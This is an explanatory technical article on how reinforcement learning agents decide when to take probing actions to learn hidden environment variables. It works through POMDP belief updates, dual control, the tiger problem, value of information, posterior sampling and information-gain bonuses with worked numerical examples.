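# How reinforcement learning agents probe their environment for hidden variables

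## What are hidden environment variables, and when must an agent act to find them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a program called the agent acts on an environment (a game, a warehouse floor, a computer screen) and learns from the results which actions work best. A hidden variable is a property of the environment that affects those results but does not appear in the agent's observations, such as how slippery the floor is, how far a dial turns for each unit of movement, or whether a motor has lost half its strength. Sometimes the agent learns the variable's value in the ordinary course of a task, but at other times it must act specifically to find it. A probe is an action the agent takes at least partly for what the result will reveal.

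Operations researchers worked out the mathematics of acting on incomplete information in the 1960s. AI researchers adopted it in the 1990s, often thinking of robots that didn't know where they were, and 2026 papers on probing still use their terms.

### Agent, environment and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic cycle. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent gets a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game or one delivery. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The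 agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

The simplest standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) writes it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

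A robot in a corridor of four squares can go east or west, and its goal is square 3. Each move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. If each square has a number the robot can see, this is an MDP. From square 2, going east reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and square 1 with probability 0.1. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, then $R(2, \text{east})$ is 0.9.

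Without the numbers, squares 1, 2 and 4 look alike, and the corridor becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP adds two items to the tuple, making it $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, here "blank" and "goal". $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. An MDP is the special case in which the observation always identifies the state.

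*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) explains that an agent may be unable to identify its state because several states give the same sensor reading, or because the sensor is noisy, like a face-recognition camera that sometimes reports the wrong person. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can then do very badly. In Spaan's example, two rooms look identical, and one action takes the agent from left to right while the other takes it from right to left. A successful move gives a reward of $r$ and a failed one gives $−r$. With $r = 1$ and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always repeats the same action gets a return of −8 at best, and one that chooses by coin flip has an expected return of 0. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates gets at least 8, compared with 10 for an agent that can tell the rooms apart.

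### Belief

Remembering everything works in principle, but the record grows at every step. The usual substitute is a belief: the agent's probability distribution over the possible values of whatever it cannot see, given its history. If the agent computes its belief correctly, nothing else in its past would help it choose better. The update is Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the old belief $b$ becomes

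$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the agent's observation would be in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues apply this update to the corridor. The robot starts on square 1, 2 or 4, each with probability one third, and goes east. Before it looks, the four squares have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It sees a blank square, which rules out the goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It goes east again and sees another blank, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now probably at the east wall and should turn round. Although it has seen only identical blank squares, its belief has sharpened because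 the update pairs each blank with the move that came before it. Probing also relies mainly on this pairing.

In large problems, finding the exact belief and the best policy based on it takes far too much computation, so practical systems approximate both.

### How hidden variables behave

Some hidden variables, like the robot's position or the wear in a machine, change at every step, so an agent's knowledge of them becomes outdated. In another of Spaan's examples, a robot moves three, four or five positions at a time around a circular corridor of 26. After two sightings of a door, the robot knows its location fairly well, but one more move, ending at a plain wall, makes it less certain again. An agent that tracks a changing variable may therefore have to gather information about it more than once.

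Others stay fixed for a whole episode. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind an agent that swings a bat of unknown weight, handles a cup with an unknown amount of liquid in it, or drives an unfamiliar car. Their hidden-parameter MDP is the tuple $(S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible parameter values and $P_\Theta$ is a prior distribution over them. Each episode begins with a fresh value θ from the prior, which then holds until the end and enters the dynamics as $T(s' \mid s,a,\theta)$. In the original model θ affects only the dynamics; *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) uses a version in which it sets the rewards as well. Formally this is a POMDP whose hidden part never moves. If the agent can see the state $s$ and only θ is hidden, the update shrinks to

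$$b'(\theta) \propto T(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\, b(\theta),$$

and evidence simply accumulates. Estimating one small parameter is also much cheaper than learning a task afresh. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this on the acrobot, a simulated double pendulum that a motor at the middle joint has to swing upright, with varying masses. An agent that estimated the hidden parameters came close to the best possible performance within 5 episodes. One that started from a model averaged over all the training variants needed 15.

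The hidden-parameter MDP assumes that the agent knows when a new episode has brought a new value, as when it can tell that it has picked up a different bat. This assumption fails under drift, an unannounced change in the rules after the agent has learned them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a fixed rule as $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and one that varies with time as $p_t(s' \mid s,a)$. Drift can follow a cycle, such as the seasons, or have no pattern. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) distinguishes gradual shifts in dynamics, changes in reward, hidden regimes that come and go, and remapped actions, as when a button starts to do something different. A long record of past results may help the agent estimate a reward that changes slowly but do harm after a sudden remapping, because most of the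 record then describes effects the actions no longer have.

The hardest case is a cause that the agent's model leaves out. The POMDP theory of Kaelbling and colleagues starts from "a complete and correct model" of how the world works, and the belief update cannot repair an incomplete or incorrect one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, and a possibility missing from $S$ has no probability to multiply. If a robot's model allows for a slippery floor but not for a loose wheel, a loose wheel will make the robot more and more certain that the floor is slippery. Models often omit confounders, which are hidden causes that make two things occur together although neither causes the other. *Position* (2026), which argues that agents should keep learning after deployment, describes a related problem: deployed agents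 face new situations outside everything they met during a finite training phase.

### When a probe is needed

Plenty of hidden variables do not call for a probe. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, give a condition for when one does, which they drew up for LatentGUIWorld, a set of test tasks for agents that operate computer screens. Let $D_t$ stand for everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, $T_z(D_t,a)$ for the distribution of what it will observe after action $a$ if the hidden variable has value $z$, and $A^*(D_t,z)$ for the right action to take afterwards. The agent needs a probe $a$ when two possible values $z_1$ and $z_2$ satisfy

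$$D_t(z_1) = D_t(z_2), \qquad T_{z_1}(D_t,a) \neq T_{z_2}(D_t,a), \qquad A^*(D_t,z_1) \neq A^*(D_t,z_2).$$

An agent must act to find a hidden variable when two possible values fit the same history, lead to different responses to some action, and call for different actions later. This assumes the agent already knows the family of rules that might apply and lacks only the variable's value for this episode.

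An agent doesn't need to experiment if its past observations already distinguish between two possible values of a hidden variable. Experimenting also won't help if every available action would produce the same results under both values. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a four-legged robot on ice whose odd gait might come from the ground or from worn actuators, the motors that drive its joints. The paper measures the problem with Fisher information, which is large when a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the probability of the data. For robots with many physical parameters, it is often close to zero in many directions, meaning that many combined changes to the parameters would barely affect the data. Sometimes the data determine a combination of parameters but not their separate values. For example, a cart's acceleration depends on motor strength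 divided by mass, so ordinary driving will never separate the two.

A hidden variable is worth finding only if its value changes the best policy. In cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the pole's mass and length affect how everything moves. But Doshi-Velez and Konidaris note that they don't change the best policy, which is to push left if the pole falls left, so an agent gains nothing by measuring them. In the acrobot task, a policy that suits one pair of masses generally does poorly on another, so the masses are worth finding out.

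The condition does not settle whether the agent must go out of its way. The action that separates the two values might be one that the task requires anyway, in which case the agent can carry on and let the answer arrive. A deliberate probe becomes unavoidable when carrying on produces the same stream of data under either value. To see why patience does not help, write Bayes' rule as odds. If $h$ is any stretch of history under the current policy π, then

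$$\frac{\Pr(z_1 \mid h)}{\Pr(z_2 \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(h \mid z_1, \pi)}{\Pr(h \mid z_2, \pi)} \times \frac{\Pr(z_1)}{\Pr(z_2)}.$$

When each history has the same probability under both values, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at their initial value, no matter how many steps the agent takes.

In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study this situation in machines with faults. A robot may not use some of its joints in its present job, or a factory may keep a spare actuator in reserve. If the idle part fails, the damaged machine produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories as a sound one, so passive data contain no information about the fault. The fault shows only when the part moves, and unless the agent tests it, that will be when a new task depends on it. Bridge inspection, a textbook POMDP, has the same structure. In some versions, only an inspection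 gives any information about the bridge's condition, and inspecting the bridge requires closing it to traffic.

### A worked example

In one task that Lu and colleagues built, the agent must straighten a picture that is out of line with its surroundings on a screen. A control turns the picture by $k$ degrees for every pixel of horizontal movement. The value of $k$ is fixed for the episode, can be negative, and isn't shown on the screen. If the picture is 90 degrees out, the agent should move the control 90 pixels when $k = 1$, 36 pixels when $k = 2.5$, and 90 pixels in the opposite direction when $k = -1$. The opening screen is identical in all three cases, and the agent can't learn $k$ by watching it, because an untouched picture stays still whatever the value of $k$.

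The agent moves the control 10 pixels, keeps hold of it, and sees that the picture has turned 25 degrees. So $k = 25/10 = 2.5$, and the remaining 65 degrees need $65/2.5 = 26$ pixels. The agent had believed $k could be any of three values, which predicted turns of 10, 25 and −10 degrees, so the observation leaves only 2.5.

The agent can identify $k$ by comparing the amount of movement with the rotation it produced. The new screen alone would not have been enough. It shows a picture 65 degrees out of line, so the agent can see that the job is unfinished, but that angle is compatible with any value of $k$.

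If the agent can read the angle only to within 1 degree, a 10-pixel probe places $k$ between 2.4 and 2.6. The agent then moves 36 pixels in total and may finish up to 3.6 degrees off. A 20-pixel probe would place $k$ between 2.45 and 2.55 and halve the maximum error. Larger probes tend to give more precise estimates, but if $k$ were larger, a 20-pixel move might already overshoot the target.

### Probes, by-products and random exploration

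The POMDP formalism does not separate probes from other actions. Kaelbling and colleagues present this as a strength because, in general, every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time as well as learning the way, and a robot that drives down a dead end and crashes also learns something.

The difference lies in why the agent chose the action. One test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if it could not see the result. If so, the action was at least partly a probe. Otherwise, whatever the agent learns is a by-product of the task, as in the crash. Rubbing a surface to estimate its friction, which Yu and colleagues cite from earlier robotics work, is close to a pure probe. The 10-pixel move is mixed, since it also covers 25 of the 90 degrees needed. But an agent that already knew $k$ would have moved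 36 pixels in one go, so the agent stopped early to get information.

Random exploration differs from both because the agent departs from its usual policy by chance, without regard to what it is uncertain about. For instance, it might take an arbitrary action one time in twenty. It may well find the revealing action by chance, and it works fine where nearly any movement exposes the hidden variable. Nguyen and Huynh compared random and targeted choice on simulated machines with a hidden fault, using the same library of diagnostic movements for both. In one set of tests, random choice detected 34% of faults, while targeted choice, which picks the movement with the largest expected reduction in risk for its cost, detected 76%. The gap depended heavily on the machine. Both methods found about 99% of faults in a simulated swimmer, but in a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, random choice found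 8.5% and targeted choice found 75%.

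## When is a probing action worth its cost?

Even a well-chosen probe uses up time, energy or reward. An agent that stops to look at a picture finishes a step later, and an engineer who closes a bridge to inspect it holds up traffic. A probe is worthwhile when the agent expects to gain more from better actions later than it loses by probing. To judge this, the agent has to estimate what it might learn and how that would change its actions.

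### Dual control

The Moscow control theorist Alexander Feldbaum posed this as a mathematical problem in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), and derived the general form of the optimal controller in *Dual control theory. II* later that year. Corva explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) that Feldbaum saw the controller of an uncertain process as having two jobs, steering the process towards a goal and disturbing it enough to learn how it responds. The same input does both, hence the name dual control.

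Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study one of the simplest cases. In its one-dimensional form, the controller chooses an input $u$ and measures $y = u\theta + e$, where θ is an unknown gain and $e$ is random noise with variance σ². If the controller's belief about θ is a normal distribution with variance $P$, the measurement reduces the variance to

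$$P' = P - \frac{P^2u^2}{\sigma^2 + Pu^2}.$$

With $P = 1$ and σ² = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance of θ at 1, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1. The controller can calculate these variances before it acts, but it can't predict whether its estimate of θ will rise or fall.

A controller learns more from large inputs, but they are also riskier, because the input multiplies any error in the estimated gain. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) calls the incentive to use larger inputs probing and the incentive to use smaller ones caution, and measures both in a two-step simulation. A constant push of 3.5 units per step drove a system away from its target, and the controller could push back through an input of unknown gain. The cost grew with the square of the distance from the target and, with a smaller weight, the square of the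 input.

In one case that Bar-Shalom and Tse tested, the gain was as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected effect of any input was zero. Four of the control rules therefore chose an input of zero. They learned nothing about the gain, had no better option at the second step, and had an average cost of 24.1. Another rule, which took into account the value of what the first input would reveal, chose an input of 2.4 and had a cost of 18.7. Bar-Shalom and Tse ran the simulation thousands of times and found that the best first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.6.

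Probing mattered much less in the other six cases, where the controller had some information about the gain's sign. Its ordinary corrections also taught it the gain. In the first of these cases, the control cost was 17.24 for a rule that ignored future learning, 17.35 for the probing rule and 17.23 for the optimum.

In some systems, every action gives the agent the same amount of information. Corva gives the example of an agent that is unsure of its position and whose sensor is equally accurate everywhere. Moving shifts the agent's estimate, but its uncertainty after the next reading is the same wherever it goes. If the sensor instead gets noisier with distance from a beacon, the agent's action affects how much it learns. In Corva's numbers, an agent that stays at the beacon ends with a variance of about 0.67, while one that moves two units away ends with 1.43. Bar-Shalom and Tse showed earlier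 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, when the control cannot affect the uncertainty, the best controller may treat its estimate as the truth, which control theorists call certainty equivalence.

The other foundation came from the control theorist Karl Johan Åström, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of planning methods in AI, credits Åström with showing that a belief adequately summarizes everything the agent has observed. Because the agent always knows its own belief, it can treat that belief as the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, though one with infinitely many states.

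### The value of an observation

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward, with both arrangements equally likely at first. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The original game restarts after the agent opens a door, but a simpler version ends there and counts later rewards in full.

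An agent that opens a door at once has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. If it listens once and then opens the door that seems safe, its expected reward is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, before subtracting the penalty of 1 for listening. Listening therefore raises the expected reward by 38.5 before the penalty. Knowing for certain which door is safe would raise it by 55, to 10.

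These differences are examples of the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with a piece of evidence than without it, in units of reward. Let $U(b)$ be the expected reward of the best door under belief $b$, and let $b_o$ be the belief after observation $o$. Then

$$\text{value of information} = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,U(b_o) - U(b).$$

A probe is worth its cost if the evidence it provides is expected to increase the agent's later reward by more than that cost. If the agent's model is correct, this expected increase is never negative, because the agent can ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

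But this test can fail badly if the agent applies it to one observation at a time. Suppose the agent has heard one report and is considering a second. With probability 0.745, the second report will agree with the first, and opening a door will be worth about 6.7. With probability 0.255, it will disagree, the belief will return to 50:50, and opening a door will be worth −45. The average is −6.5, the same as opening a door now. The second report therefore has no value on its own, because neither result would make the agent prefer the other door.

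An agent that listened only when the next report by itself would raise its expected reward by more than the penalty for listening would listen once, open a door, and expect a total of −7.5. It would overlook the option of listening again if a second report contradicted the first.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

To take such later options into account, the agent needs the value of a belief, $V(b)$: the total reward it can expect from now on if it starts with belief $b$ and always acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines this value in terms of itself:

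$$V(b) = \max_{a}\left[\sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\right].$$

The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects from action $a$, averaged over the states it might be in. This is −1 for listening and −45 for opening a door with a 50:50 belief. The second sum is the value the agent expects after that action. $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$ is the probability of each observation, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief the agent would hold after taking $a$ and seeing $o$. $V(b_{a,o})$ is the reward it could expect from that point on, including the effects of further probes. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of future rewards, and the maximum gives the value of the best action.

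A probe increases the second sum in the equation because its possible results lead to beliefs under which the agent can act better. The equation includes no separate reward for information. If no result would change the belief, the agent gains nothing from the action beyond its reward and its effect on the world.

Smallwood and Sondik proved, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), that with a limited number of steps left, the value is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the belief. Its graph is made of straight segments and sags in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain. In the tiger problem, let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth $110p - 100$, and opening the left door is worth $10 - 110p$. The higher of the two values forms a V, with a minimum of −45 at $p = 0.5$.

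An observation moves the belief to one of several points whose probability-weighted average is the starting belief. Because the value curve is convex, the average value at those points is never below the value at the starting point, so information never has negative value. This also explains why the second report is worthless. From $p = 0.85$, the report moves the belief to either 0.97 or 0.5, and both points lie on the same straight arm of the V. The agent gains only if the possible new beliefs lie on different segments, and the option to keep listening adds segments.

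Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the first sum looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model and update make the belief match the true frequencies, so the expected reward is the real average. If the model is wrong, this is not guaranteed. For example, an agent might think its hearing is 99% accurate when it is really 85%. After two reports that agree, it will put the risk of meeting the tiger at about 1 in 10,000, when the real risk is 3%.

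### When to stop listening

Contradictory reports cancel out, so the agent only has to track the lead, meaning how many more reports have placed the tiger on one side than on the other. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Solving the Bellman equation for the single game gives these values:

| Lead | Probability that the favoured door is safe | Value of opening it now | Value of listening, then acting optimally |
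|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | +5.2 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | +6.2 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | +7.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | +8.6 |

The agent should listen until one side leads by three reports, then open the other door. This takes 4.2 reports on average, so the expected total is 9.4 − 4.2 = 5.2. If the agent stops at a lead of two, it saves about one and a half reports but meets the tiger 3% of the time instead of 0.5%, and the total falls to 4.0. If it waits for a lead of four, the total is 4.2, because the extra listening subtracts more than the lower risk of meeting the tiger adds.

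How much to probe also depends on what else the agent could do with its time. In the original version, where the game restarts and future rewards are discounted, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two reports is enough, because each extra report delays every later game. Even without the discount, an agent that opens at a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, compared with 0.98 for one that waits for three. Less accurate probes must be repeated more. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered listening accuracy to 65%, the required lead rose from two to five.

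### When the environment itself is unknown

In the tiger problem, the agent knows the rules and lacks only the tiger's position. The same method works for an agent that doesn't know what its actions do or which of them pay. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a decision process that treats the agent's belief about the unknown environment as part of the state. If θ stands for the unknown environment, the state is the pair $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the visible state and $b$ is the belief about θ. The Bellman equation becomes

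$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\left[R(s,a,\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\,V(s',b')\right].$$

Here $s'$ contains everything the agent sees after acting, including the reward, and $b'$ is its updated belief about θ. The unknown θ may be a single number, as in many hidden-parameter MDPs, or a table of transition probabilities. For a table, the agent can store its belief as counts of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Every step then adds one to a count, and a probe is a step the agent takes partly to change the counts.

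*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that this is the same idea as Feldbaum's dual control. Ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, whereas dual control also plans for future ones.

A small example shows how such planning leads to probes. A machine has two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it gives 1. If only one pull remains, the agent should take the first lever, because the second gives only 0.1 on average. With ten pulls left, using only the first lever earns 5. If the agent tries the second lever first, it has a 10% chance of earning 10. Otherwise it wastes one pull, switches to the first lever, and earns 4.5 from the other nine. The average is 5.05, so the agent should try the second lever. With $n$ pulls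 left, trying the second lever first is better whenever the chance that it works is above $1/(n+1)$.

The agent receives no bonus for curiosity. It makes the trial pull because it expects to lose 0.4 on that pull but gain 0.45 over the next nine by using what it learns. By the same reasoning, with eight pulls left the threshold is 11%, so the agent never tries the second lever and never finds out if it was wrong. An optimal agent stops probing when it expects to lose more reward by probing further than it would gain from the knowledge, which may be long before it knows the truth.

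"Optimal" here means best on average over the environments in the agent's prior. If the designers set the prior chance of a good second lever at 1% when half of all such machines actually have one, an agent with ten pulls will miss it every time. The calculation also assumes that the reward reflects every downside of a probe, including irreversible harm.

### Posterior sampling

Planning over beliefs takes so much computation that many agents use a shortcut. In posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), the agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to the probabilities in its belief. It acts for an episode as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its belief and draws again. It only has to plan for a fully known environment, which is far easier.

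Posterior sampling explores sensibly in the two-lever example. In about one episode in ten, the agent samples the hypothesis that the second lever gives a reward, so it pulls that lever. It then knows whether the hypothesis is true for every later episode with the same machine. Posterior sampling tends to find good actions and drop bad ones when acting on a hypothesis is also the way to test it.

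Posterior sampling fails when the information comes from an action that no informed agent would take. Suppose a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sign names the safe one. Reading the sign gives a reward of −1, opening the safe door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. An agent that reads the sign and opens the safe door earns 9 in total. A posterior-sampling agent samples a location for the tiger and follows the best plan for that location, which is to open the other door immediately. It never reads the sign, because an agent that already knew the safe door would gain nothing from doing so. Its choice of door is therefore a guess, with an expected reward of −45. For the same reason, it never listens for the tiger.

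How much reward this loses in the long run depends on how long the hidden variable stays fixed. If the tiger is behind the same door in every episode, opening one door reveals where it is, and the agent makes no further mistakes. If the tiger moves at the start of each episode, the agent earns an average of 54 less reward per episode than one that reads the sign, and more experience doesn't close the gap. Drawing a new hypothesis at every step doesn't help either, because the agent still goes straight to a door whichever hypothesis it draws.

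Another shortcut, QMDP, has the opposite weakness. The agent averages over the hypotheses but plans as though all uncertainty will disappear after its next action. Listening then looks worth 9, a penalty of 1 followed by a certain reward of 10, so the agent listens. But any other delay seems to remove the uncertainty just as well. If the agent could wait for a penalty of 0.5, waiting would look worth 9.5, so it would wait forever.

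### How hard it is to plan the best probes

The Bellman equation over beliefs defines the best policy, but solving it exactly is rarely practical. A plan for the tiger problem must give an action for every sequence of reports the agent might hear. With three actions and two possible reports, there are 27 plans for two steps and more than 14 million for four. Kaelbling and colleagues shorten the list by discarding every plan that isn't best under any belief, which leaves five of the 27. For larger problems, the shortened list can still be far too long.

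Exact planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size. Researchers widely believe that some of those problems take exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every POMDP.

Exact planning is still PSPACE-hard even if the hidden variable never changes during an episode. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this case in latent MDPs, where each episode takes place in one of $M$ environments and the agent isn't told which. A latent MDP is a hidden-parameter MDP with $M$ possible parameter values. Approximate planning is feasible when $M$ is small. Point-based value iteration, for example, solves the Bellman equation only at selected beliefs. Over an episode of $H$ steps, it comes within $\varepsilon H^2$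 of the best return, where $\varepsilon$ is the spacing between the selected beliefs, and its running time grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(M)}$. The best policy that looks only at the current state guarantees just $1/M$ of the best return.

Control engineers ran into the same obstacle. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes the optimal dual controller as computationally intractable and discusses approximations, many of which add some form of probing to a cautious controller. Exact solutions exist for special cases. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for a linear system with a single input, where the controller has to perform well against the worst disturbances and parameters instead of on average. The controller adds a random component to its input until it has enough data. Rantzer assumes that the controller already knows how the system behaves without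 any input, so it only has to learn the input's effect.

Wang and colleagues replace the normal random term in the belief update with one that takes countably many values. They prove that the Bellman equation over beliefs then has a unique solution in a suitable class of functions, and that standard iterative methods converge to it. They do not establish how close this solution is to that of the original problem. Other researchers train agents to approximate the optimal policy. In VariBAD, for example, a neural network maintains an approximate belief.

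### How hard it is to learn the possible environments

All of this planning assumes that the agent knows what the $M$ environments are like. If it has to learn that as well, computation is no longer the only problem, because the agent may also need an enormous amount of experience. Kwon and colleagues prove that for some latent MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

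$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Leaving aside ε and a constant factor, 15 states and 3 actions give about 3,400 episodes for three environments and about 450,000 for seven.

The proof uses something like a combination lock. Only one sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward, and only in one of the environments. A wrong sequence gives no hint about which of its actions were right, so the agent can't work out the combination one action at a time. Each environment on its own is simple and has deterministic transitions.

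This is a worst case, and Kwon and colleagues identify conditions under which the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially. Under the easiest condition, someone tells the agent after each episode which environment it was in. The agent still has to act without knowing this, but it can assign its data to the correct environment afterwards. Its total reward then falls short of what its planning method could achieve with the true model by an amount that grows as the square root of the number of steps.

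When the agent isn't told which environment it was in, it has to infer this from what happened during the episode. Kwon and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions. For every action in every state, the probabilities of what happens next must differ by at least δ between any two environments. The agent must also start with a roughly correct model of each environment, and the episodes must be long enough. The required length grows as $1/\delta^4$, so halving δ makes it 16 times longer.

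An agent can learn the rough starting models itself, but it needs short action sequences whose results distinguish the environments and a known exploration policy that can reach every state. This takes a lot of data even in small problems. In a test with three environments, seven states and two actions, Kwon and colleagues used a million four-step episodes, followed by 5,000 longer ones, and the method still failed when δ was below 0.2. In a separate test with seven environments, agents that started from poor models settled on inferior policies, while those that started from good models did as well as agents that were told the true environment after each episode.

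The requirement that environments differ under every action also removes the need for deliberate probes, because an agent will identify its environment whatever it does if the episode is long enough. A machine with a broken spare actuator doesn't meet this requirement, since actions that don't use the spare can't reveal the fault. The tiger problem doesn't meet it either if the agent can stand still and hear nothing. The guarantee for agents that must infer their environment therefore doesn't cover the problems in which choosing the right probe matters most.

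## Can an agent be rewarded for gaining information?

The Bellman equation over beliefs needs no separate reward for information, but solving it exactly is rarely practical. Designers therefore often use a simpler agent, which plans only a step or two ahead or learns by ordinary trial and error, and pay it for learning. At each step the agent then receives

$$R(s,a) + \alpha B,$$

where $B$ measures how informative the step is and the weight α sets how much reward a unit of information is worth. The designer has to choose both. With a poor choice of $B$, the agent may end up watching random noise, and with too large an α it may go on studying its surroundings when it should be doing its job.

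### Information gain

The standard choice for $B$ is information gain, the expected fall in the belief's uncertainty after a probe. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_z b(z)\log_2 b(z)$, where $z$ runs over the possible values of the hidden variable. Entropy is 0 bits when the agent is certain, 1 bit when two values are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The information gain of probe $a$ is the entropy now minus the expected entropy afterwards:

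$$IG(a) = H(b) - \sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,H(b_{a,o}).$$

Averaged over all possible results, an observation never raises the entropy of the agent's belief, but a single result can. In the tiger problem, a second report that contradicts the first takes the belief from 85% back to 50%, and the entropy rises from 0.61 bits to 1 bit.

If the probe doesn't change the hidden variable, Bayes' rule gives $b_{a,o}(z)/b(z) = \Pr(o\mid z,a)/\Pr(o\mid a,b)$. Substituting this into the definition turns it round:

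$$IG(a) = \sum_{z,o} b(z)\Pr(o\mid z,a)\log_2\frac{\Pr(o\mid z,a)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)} = H(o\mid a) - \sum_z b(z)\,H(o\mid z,a).$$

The information an agent expects to gain from a probe is the mutual information between the hidden variable and the probe's result. *Scaling active inference* (2019) lists expected Bayesian surprise and the expected fall in entropy as other names for this quantity. It is often easier to use when written as the amount that knowing the hidden variable would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the result. A probe is therefore informative if the agent can't predict the result now but could if it knew the hidden variable.

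In the tiger problem, both results are equally likely for the first report, so $H(o\mid a)$ is 1 bit. An agent that knew where the tiger was would still have 0.61 bits of uncertainty about what it would hear, because 15% of reports are wrong. The information gain is the difference, 0.39 bits.

An agent that looks only one report ahead skips the second report, even though its information gain is 0.21 bits. If the agent receives a reward of α for each bit, it will keep listening as long as α times the information gain exceeds the penalty of 1.

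| Lead | Information gain of the next report | α needed to keep a one-step agent listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 bits | none, since listening already pays |
| 1 | 0.21 bits | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.050 bits | 20 |
| 3 | 0.0095 bits | 105 |

With α between 20 and 105, the one-step agent listens until one side leads by three reports, which is the best policy for the single game. With α = 10, it opens a door once one side leads by two. The bonus can therefore replace a lot of planning. But the right range for α came from the optimal policy, so this example doesn't show how to choose α without the planning that the bonus is meant to replace.

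### Surprise and random noise

Computing information gain requires a belief, which many learning agents don't have. An older bonus that takes less computation uses prediction error. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a design from 1990 with two neural networks, a world model and a controller. The world model predicts what will follow each action. The controller chooses the actions and earns more reward the larger the prediction error. This works well in many deterministic environments, where the model's errors shrink as it learns and the controller has to explore elsewhere to earn reward.

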